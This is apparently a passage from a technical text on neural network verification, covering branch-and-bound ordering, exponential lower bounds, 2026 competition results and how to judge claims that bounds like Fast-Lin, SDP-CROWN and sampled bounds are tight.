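The order in which the verifier explores the parts also matters. A simple implementation explores them in the order it created them. Zhang and colleagues show the disadvantage with a small network that has a bound of −2.1 on the whole region and bounds of −1.8 and −2 on the two halves. The simple implementation splits the first half first, which leaves L_t at −2, and finds a violation only after bounding seven parts. Oliva starts with the half whose bound is −2 and finds the violation after bounding five.

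Oliva scores each part by its bound and the number of splits that produced it. A low bound suggests that the output may actually be low there, and after many splits the bound is less likely to be low only because of the relaxation. One version of Oliva always picks the most promising part, while the other sometimes picks a less promising one at random, especially early in the run, so a repeated run can find violations that the first one missed.

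On 690 problems with digit and photograph classifiers, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing methods on digits and up to 80 times faster on photographs. The gains were greatest on instances where the property was false, because verifying a true property requires splitting every part whose bound is not above 0. If the verifier's choice of split depends only on the part, it ends up with the same parts regardless of the order in which it processes them.

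To have a useful L_t when time runs out, the verifier should always split the part with the lowest bound, because splitting any other part cannot raise L_t.

### Instances that need exponentially many parts

Some very simple networks require a huge number of parts. Take n inputs between −1 and 1, apply the running example to each, and add the results:

F(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ) + 0.3.

The output is 0.3 everywhere. The triangle program's first bound is 0.3 − n/2, because it underestimates each of the n copies by ½.

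A verifier that uses the triangle program needs at least 2^n parts to prove F > 0. Every neuron depends on a single input, so both kinds of split produce boxes. Suppose a part contains two corners of the input region that differ in coordinate i. Then xᵢ still ranges over all of [−1, 1], and the program still allows the ith copy to be −½ while the other copies are 0, their true value. The part's bound is therefore at most −0.2, and the part stays open. So each verified part contains at most one of the 2^n corners.

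With splits at 0, the gap falls by 0.5 each time the number of parts doubles. For 30 inputs, the gap starts at 15. It is still 10 with about a thousand parts and 5 with about a million, and it reaches 0 with about a billion. Complete clipping needed roughly that many parts for the simulated drone, which took 22 hours. At the same speed, 40 inputs would take about two and a half years.

This lower bound does not depend on any assumption about P and NP, but it applies only to relaxations that treat each ReLU separately. Adding the equation ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(−xᵢ) = xᵢ for each input makes the first bound exact, so the verifier does not need to split.

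More generally, unless P = NP, branch and bound with any bounding method and splitting rule that take polynomial time per part needs more than polynomially many parts on some instances. Otherwise, it would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the number of parts must grow exponentially with the number of neurons for some networks, because the 3-SAT construction described earlier uses only a few neurons per variable and clause.

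Small instances of a hard problem can still be easy. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. The time limit averaged about 100 seconds per network, and four tools settled all 100.

Another set, Relusplitter, takes existing instances and rewrites their networks so that stable neurons become unstable while the output stays the same. This raises the limit of 2^k parts without changing m. The two leading tools still settled all 120 instances in the set, which includes the original networks.

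### Solved and unsolved instances in 2026

In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, proving 1,982 and finding violations in 1,182. It gave one wrong answer and left the other 208 instances unsettled. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 instances with no wrong answers. Its developers wrote the verifier in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs CROWN, α-CROWN and an attack but never branches. The table compares its proofs with those of α,β-CROWN on four benchmarks.

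| Benchmark | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classification | 161 | 418 |
| Relusplitter | 28 | 96 |

On the malware classifiers, a single bound was nearly always tight enough. On the other benchmarks, α,β-CROWN found more than twice as many proofs as the single bound did. α,β-CROWN also uses extra constraints and integer programming, so branching does not account for the whole difference.

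Another benchmark tests whether tools miss violations, using violating inputs hidden where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. SuperSimple's attack found none, while α,β-CROWN found violations in 45 of the 60 instances. The value A_t from a standard attack can therefore be well above m, which makes the measured gap larger than the true one.

Ladner and colleagues also describe a larger experiment on networks trained to be verifiable. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties, and about 5% of the runs (2,994) timed out. The share varied widely between the six networks. It was 6.58% for one photograph classifier at ε = 2/255 and 14.33% for a wider version of the same network.

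These timeouts leave it unclear which of the two networks is more robust. The verifier certified 66.04% of test images for the narrower network and 60.28% for the wider one, but some of the images that timed out may also be robust. The true share of robust images could be as high as 72.62% for the narrower network and 74.61% for the wider one.

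## How to read a claim that a verifier is tight

When authors call a bound tight, they may be comparing it with the exact value on a small network, the result of an attack, another verifier's bound, the best bound that a family of relaxations allows, or other ways to enclose a single neuron. Only a comparison with the exact value measures how loose the bound is.

### Exact values on small networks

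Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with exact results on two networks that classify digits and have 20 neurons per layer. The table gives the average exact distortion divided by the average certified radius, in the ℓ∞ norm, for three choices of the wrong class.

| Wrong class | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Second most likely | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Random | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Least likely | 2.6 | 3.4 |

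Their summary puts the gap at 2 to 3 times, which fits all but one of the six figures. The figures measure how loose Fast-Lin is on these networks but give no upper bound on its looseness for larger ones. Adding a layer increased the ratio in every row, which is a reason to expect larger ratios in deeper networks.

The same problem arises outside neural networks. In *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation*, Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) studied how to schedule electricity generation so that the grid can withstand the loss of any one line. They wrote the problem as a sequence of operations like those in a ReLU network and used interval bound propagation (IBP) to bound the best possible economic surplus. For grids with up to 617 nodes, an exact solver found the true optimum, and the average gap was below 3.98% of that optimum at every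 size. They also computed bounds for grids with up to 8,316 nodes, where the exact solver ran into memory limits. Those bounds are valid, but the results on small grids do not show how tight they are.

### Attack values and other verifiers' bounds

Weng and colleagues could not compute exact results for their larger networks, so they compared Fast-Lin with two substitutes, the distance at which an attack succeeded and the radius certified by a linear program. Fast-Lin's bounds look very different depending on which one is used. All figures are again for the ℓ∞ norm, with a random wrong class.

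| Network | Attack distance divided by certified radius | Shortfall from the linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 4.2 | 9% |
| Digits, 3 layers of 1,024 | 6.7 | 9% |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 16 | too slow to compute |
| Photographs, 5 layers of 2,048 | 14 | too slow to compute |
| Photographs, 6 layers of 2,048 | 21 | too slow to compute |
| Photographs, 7 layers of 1,024 | 16 | too slow to compute |

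The attack column gives upper limits on the ratio between the average true distortion and the average certified radius. A figure near 1 would prove that both the certificate and the attack are close to the true distortion on average. A figure of 21 could come from a loose bound, a weak attack, or both. On the small networks, the attack's average distance was 4% above the exact value with two layers and 19% above it with three. If attacks worked that well on the six-layer network, most of the factor of 21 would come from loose bounds, but nobody has checked this.

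Weng and colleagues also list results from CLEVER, which estimates the distortion from sampled gradients. For the six-layer network, its estimate is about 15 times the certified radius. But CLEVER gives no guarantee, and on the small networks its estimates were only slightly more than half the exact distortion.

The 9% in the last column shows that Fast-Lin loses little compared with a much slower method, which helps in choosing between them. It does not show that either method is close to the true distortion. On the small networks, Fast-Lin was within 7% of the most thorough linear program, yet both certified less than half the exact distortion.

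For the large networks, the linear program used Fast-Lin's intervals for the hidden neurons, so any looseness in those intervals affected both results. The effect is visible on the small two-layer network under the ℓ₂ norm, where Fast-Lin's radius was 17% below that of the linear program with shared intervals, but 32% below that of the version that computed every interval by linear programming.

### An improvement factor is not an approximation ratio

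Suppose the true distortion is 1, an old method certifies a radius of 0.001, and a new one certifies 0.1. The new radius is 100 times larger than the old one, but the true distortion is still 10 times the new radius. If the true distortion were 50, the new radius would still be 100 times larger than the old one, but the true distortion would be 500 times the new radius.

If a new valid radius is k times an old one, the old method's ratio r₀/r was at least k, because the new radius cannot exceed r₀. The improvement therefore proves that the old bound was loose by at least a factor of k, but it does not limit how loose the new bound could be.

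One of the simplest certificates multiplies the norms of the weight matrices to get a Lipschitz constant. On Weng and colleagues' three-layer digit classifier, for example, its average radius was 0.00007, while Fast-Lin's was 0.022, roughly 300 times larger. The attack distance was still 6.7 times Fast-Lin's radius.

A larger certified radius after a change in training is also ambiguous, since the network may have become more robust or merely easier to bound. Adversarial training raised Fast-Lin's average certified radius on the three-layer classifier from 0.022 to 0.173. An attack broke the ordinary network at an average distance of 0.148, which is less than the trained network's certified radius, so the trained network is more robust on average. With four layers, the trained network's average certified radius was 0.112, below the ordinary network's average attack distance of 0.130, so these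 averages do not show which network is more robust.

### The best bound in a family and the tightest shape for a neuron

Some claims of tightness are theorems about a family of methods, such as Salman and colleagues' convex relaxation barrier for methods that relax each ReLU separately. A verifier that reaches this limit is as tight as any method in the family can be, but its bound may still be far from the true value, as it was on their ordinary digit classifier.

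A claim that a relaxation is tight for a single neuron is even weaker evidence that the output bound is tight. The triangle is the tightest convex shape for one ReLU, but the triangle program's bound for the running example is ½ too low. CROWN's rule of choosing the lower line with the smallest area gives an even looser bound on the same example. The errors of many neurons can combine to make the output bound loose, although the area around each neuron is small.

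The best relaxation also depends on the input region. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SDP-CROWN* that the tightest linear bound on a box need not be the tightest on a ball inside it, and they use this to improve bounds for ℓ₂ balls.

### What SDP-CROWN's factor of √n compares

Bound propagation usually handles an ℓ₂ ball of radius ρ by enclosing it in a box and choosing linear bounds that hold on the whole box. With n coordinates, the corners of the box are √n·ρ from the centre, so the bounds have to cover many points outside the ball. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of these bounds but recomputes their constant terms for the ball. The formula for the new constants comes from a semidefinite relaxation and adds only one parameter per layer, so the method is still much faster than solving a full semidefinite program.

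Chiu and colleagues' abstract describes the new bound as up to √n times tighter than bounds that treat each neuron separately. The theorem behind this covers an expression c·ReLU(x), where c is a vector of weights and x lies in an ℓ₂ ball of radius ρ centred at 0. This is a single ReLU layer with no weight matrix before it. Both methods produce a lower bound g·x + h with the same slopes g. Their constant terms are

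- h = −ρ·(sum of |gᵢ| over the negative slopes) for bound propagation, and
- h = −ρ·√(sum of gᵢ² over the negative slopes) for SDP-CROWN.

The sum in the first formula is between 1 and √n times the square root in the second. It is √n times as large only if all n slopes are negative and equal. If only one slope is negative, the two constants are the same. The factor is at most √n, although the experimental section of *SDP-CROWN* has "at least" in one place.

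Even when the constant improves by the full factor, the final bound improves by less. Take

f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − … − ReLU(x₁₀₀), on the ℓ₂ ball of radius 1 around 0.

Every slope is −½. The constant is −50 for bound propagation and −5 for SDP-CROWN, smaller in magnitude by a factor of √100 = 10. The linear part g·x has a minimum of −5 on the ball, so the final lower bounds are −55 and −10, a factor of 5.5 apart. The true minimum is −10, reached when every coordinate is 0.1, so SDP-CROWN's bound is exact here.

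With suitable slopes, SDP-CROWN is exact for every c in this special case. But the minimum is then −ρ times the Euclidean length of the negative part of c, which can be calculated without a verifier. For balls centred elsewhere and for networks with several layers, Chiu and colleagues prove that their bounds are valid but don't give an improvement factor. They write that the improvement "cannot be analyzed analytically" and measure it instead.

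The theorem therefore does not limit how far SDP-CROWN's bound can be from a real network's true minimum. Since the method runs in polynomial time, its bound cannot guarantee an approximation ratio for all networks unless P = NP.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

To test SDP-CROWN, Chiu and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. They compared it with accuracy under attack, the share that the network classifies correctly and for which an attack finds no violation. The true share of images on which the network is both correct and robust lies between the two.

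The evaluation used 200 images for each of nine networks. The table shows four of those networks, with every radius in the ℓ₂ norm. The last column is for the simple certificate that multiplies the norms of the layers.

| Network | Radius | Under attack | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 29% |
| Digits, large convolutional | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 0% | 77% |
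| Photographs, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 0% | 33% |
| Photographs, large convolutional | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |

The last network has about 65,000 neurons, too many for earlier semidefinite methods. On this network, SDP-CROWN verified 25 times as many images as α-CROWN, but only 1.3 times as many as a simple certificate based on the product of layer norms, which takes about a second to compute. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all nine networks to keep this product small, so the simple certificate did unusually well. The results may not carry over to ordinary networks. Tang found in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) that the tightness of linear bounds can depend heavily on the trained network.

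On the largest network, 9 percentage points separate certified accuracy from accuracy under attack, which amounts to 18 of the 200 images. Let C be the certified accuracy, T the true share of correct and robust images, and P the accuracy under attack. Then

P − C = (T − C) + (P − T).

The term T − C counts robust images that the verifier failed to prove robust, because its bound was too loose or it ran out of time. The term P − T counts images for which a violation exists but the attack missed it. We cannot tell from P and C alone how the 9 points divide between the two terms. A stronger attack could reduce the difference without any change to the verifier. Treating P as the true share would mean taking every failed attack as proof of robustness. Gokavarapu and colleagues reject that inference because a search that finds nothing does not cover all the inputs.

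A slower verifier can sometimes separate the two terms. On the fully connected digit classifier, a semidefinite method named BM-Full certified 53% of the images, at about 0.3 hours per image. The true share of robust images is therefore between 53% and 54%, and at least 20.5 of the 21.5 points between SDP-CROWN and the attack are due to SDP-CROWN's loose bounds. BM-Full was practical on only this one of the nine networks, so this is the comparison's only direct test of the abstract's claim that SDP-CROWN approaches the tightness of computationally intensive semidefinite methods. SDP-CROWN fell well short, though it took only 2.5 seconds per image. On the other eight networks, certified accuracy was 3 to 10 points below accuracy under attack.

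Certified accuracy depends only on whether each bound is above 0. If the true minimum margin is 5 and the certified bound is 0.1, the image counts as verified despite a gap of 4.9. If the true minimum is 0.1 and the bound is −0.01, the image does not count, although the gap is only 0.11. A network with large margins can therefore have a high certified accuracy even when the bounds are very loose.

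The choice of radius matters for the same reason. The difference between the two accuracies is small at a tiny radius, where nearly every correctly classified image is robust and easy to verify, and at a very large one, where the attack succeeds on nearly every image and almost nothing is left to verify. It may be large in between. Chiu and colleagues also plotted average bounds over a range of radii on three of the networks, which gives a fuller picture than a single radius, particularly where the attack has not yet found a negative margin.

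### What an average can hide

Suppose two verifiers are tested on 100 instances, and the true minimum is 0.5 on every instance. Verifier A has a gap of 0.02 on 98 instances and 9 on the other two. Verifier B has a gap of 0.4 on all 100.

| | Average gap | Median gap | Largest gap | Instances verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 0.2 | 0.02 | 9 | 98 |
| Verifier B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 100 |

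A's average gap is half of B's and its median gap is a twentieth of B's, but only B proves every property, because A's certified bound is −8.5 on its two bad instances. A user who needs all 100 proofs needs B, but would choose A if they looked only at the average or the median.

In Tekeler and colleagues' results, the average gap was below 3.98% at every grid size with exact results, but the gap on one 617-node grid was 22.56%. Each size had 25 instances, so that grid added only about 0.9 percentage points to the average.

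A ratio of two averages can hide much looser bounds on individual images. Suppose two images have true distortions of 0.15 and 0.01 and certified radii of 0.075 and 0.0001. The ratio of the averages is 2.1, but the individual ratios are 2 and 100. The second image hardly affects the result because both of its distances are small. Weng and colleagues' published figures are averages over 100 images, so a ratio of 2.5 between two of them doesn't mean that all or even most of the images have ratios near 2.5.

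An average gap also depends on which instances it includes. If it covers only those that an exact solver solved in time, it may leave out the instances with the loosest bounds.

### Bounds that hold with stated confidence

Some verifiers obtain tighter bounds by accepting a small probability that a bound is wrong. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) describes one such method. It runs the network on random inputs from the region, records the lowest and highest values that reach each hidden neuron, and uses these intervals in CROWN or a similar method. Sampled intervals are usually narrower than computed ones, so the linear bounds become tighter. But the soundness proof for linear bounds holds only if each interval contains every value that can reach the neuron, and a random sample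 can miss the extremes.

One guarantee from random sampling covers most of the input region but not all of it. For one limit of one neuron, 4,603 random inputs are enough for 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of the region pushes the neuron beyond the sampled limit, since 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.01. Covering all neurons takes more samples. This guarantee does little against an attacker, who can pick an input from the remaining 0.1%.

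Marzari and colleagues widen each sampled interval by a margin to cover the whole region. They compute the margin from the spacing of the most extreme samples, using extreme value theory, the statistics of minima and maxima. The stated confidence depends on the assumption that the extreme samples follow a certain limiting distribution. They acknowledge that ReLU networks lack the smoothness that would justify this assumption. They suggest splitting every ReLU into its two linear cases first, but that can produce exponentially many parts.

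The confidence also has to cover all the neurons at once. A network with m neurons has 2m limits. If each is wrong with probability at most p, all of them hold with probability at least 1 − 2mp. For 1,000 neurons and an overall confidence of 99%, p can be at most 0.000005. In one of their experiments, p is 0.01, which gives 99% confidence for a single limit but no guarantee for a whole network of that size. Branch and bound increases the risk further because each part needs new estimates, and their stated confidence of 1 − 2mp allows for only one set.

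A small network in their work shows both the benefit and the risk of using sampled intervals. Its exact output range is −33 to about 18.9, and CROWN alone gives bounds of −42 and 24.3. With the widened sampled intervals, CROWN's lower bound rises to −34.9, which reduces its distance from the true minimum from 9 to 1.9, while the upper bound stays at 24.3. But when they applied sampling and the extra margin directly to the output, the upper limit was 18.83, which is invalid because it is slightly below the true maximum. CROWN's final bounds were still valid because its relaxation left enough slack.

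They also compared their method with exact values on a larger digit classifier, for one image and all ten outputs. The average gap between the lower bounds and the exact values was 0.45 for α-CROWN and 0.18 with sampling. All 20 upper and lower bounds were valid. The smaller gap is good evidence that sampling gives tighter bounds on that image, but 20 valid bounds are too few to confirm a failure rate below 1%.

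Other results compare statistical bounds with proven ones. Averaged over ten images per network, the statistical radius was 1.6 to 3.62 times CROWN's, but it holds only with a stated confidence, while CROWN's is proven. On two image benchmarks from earlier verification competitions, α,β-CROWN left 8 of 96 instances "unknown". The sampling method classed all eight as safe with at least 99% confidence, which does not make them "verified" in the usual sense. Marzari and colleagues put the loss of confidence at 0.01%, but 99% confidence allows a 1% probability of error per instance. Even if all the assumptions hold, the probability of at least one error among the eight could be as high as 8%.

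### Questions to ask about a claim

- What is the reference value: the exact value, an attack, another verifier's bound, or a limit for one family of relaxations?
- Which error measure do the authors use, and do they report the worst case as well as the average?
- Which networks did they test, how large were they, and how did the authors train them?
- Which norm and radius did they choose, and do they show results at other radii?
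- What time limit did each verifier have, and on what hardware?
- How many instances stayed "unknown", and do the averages include them?
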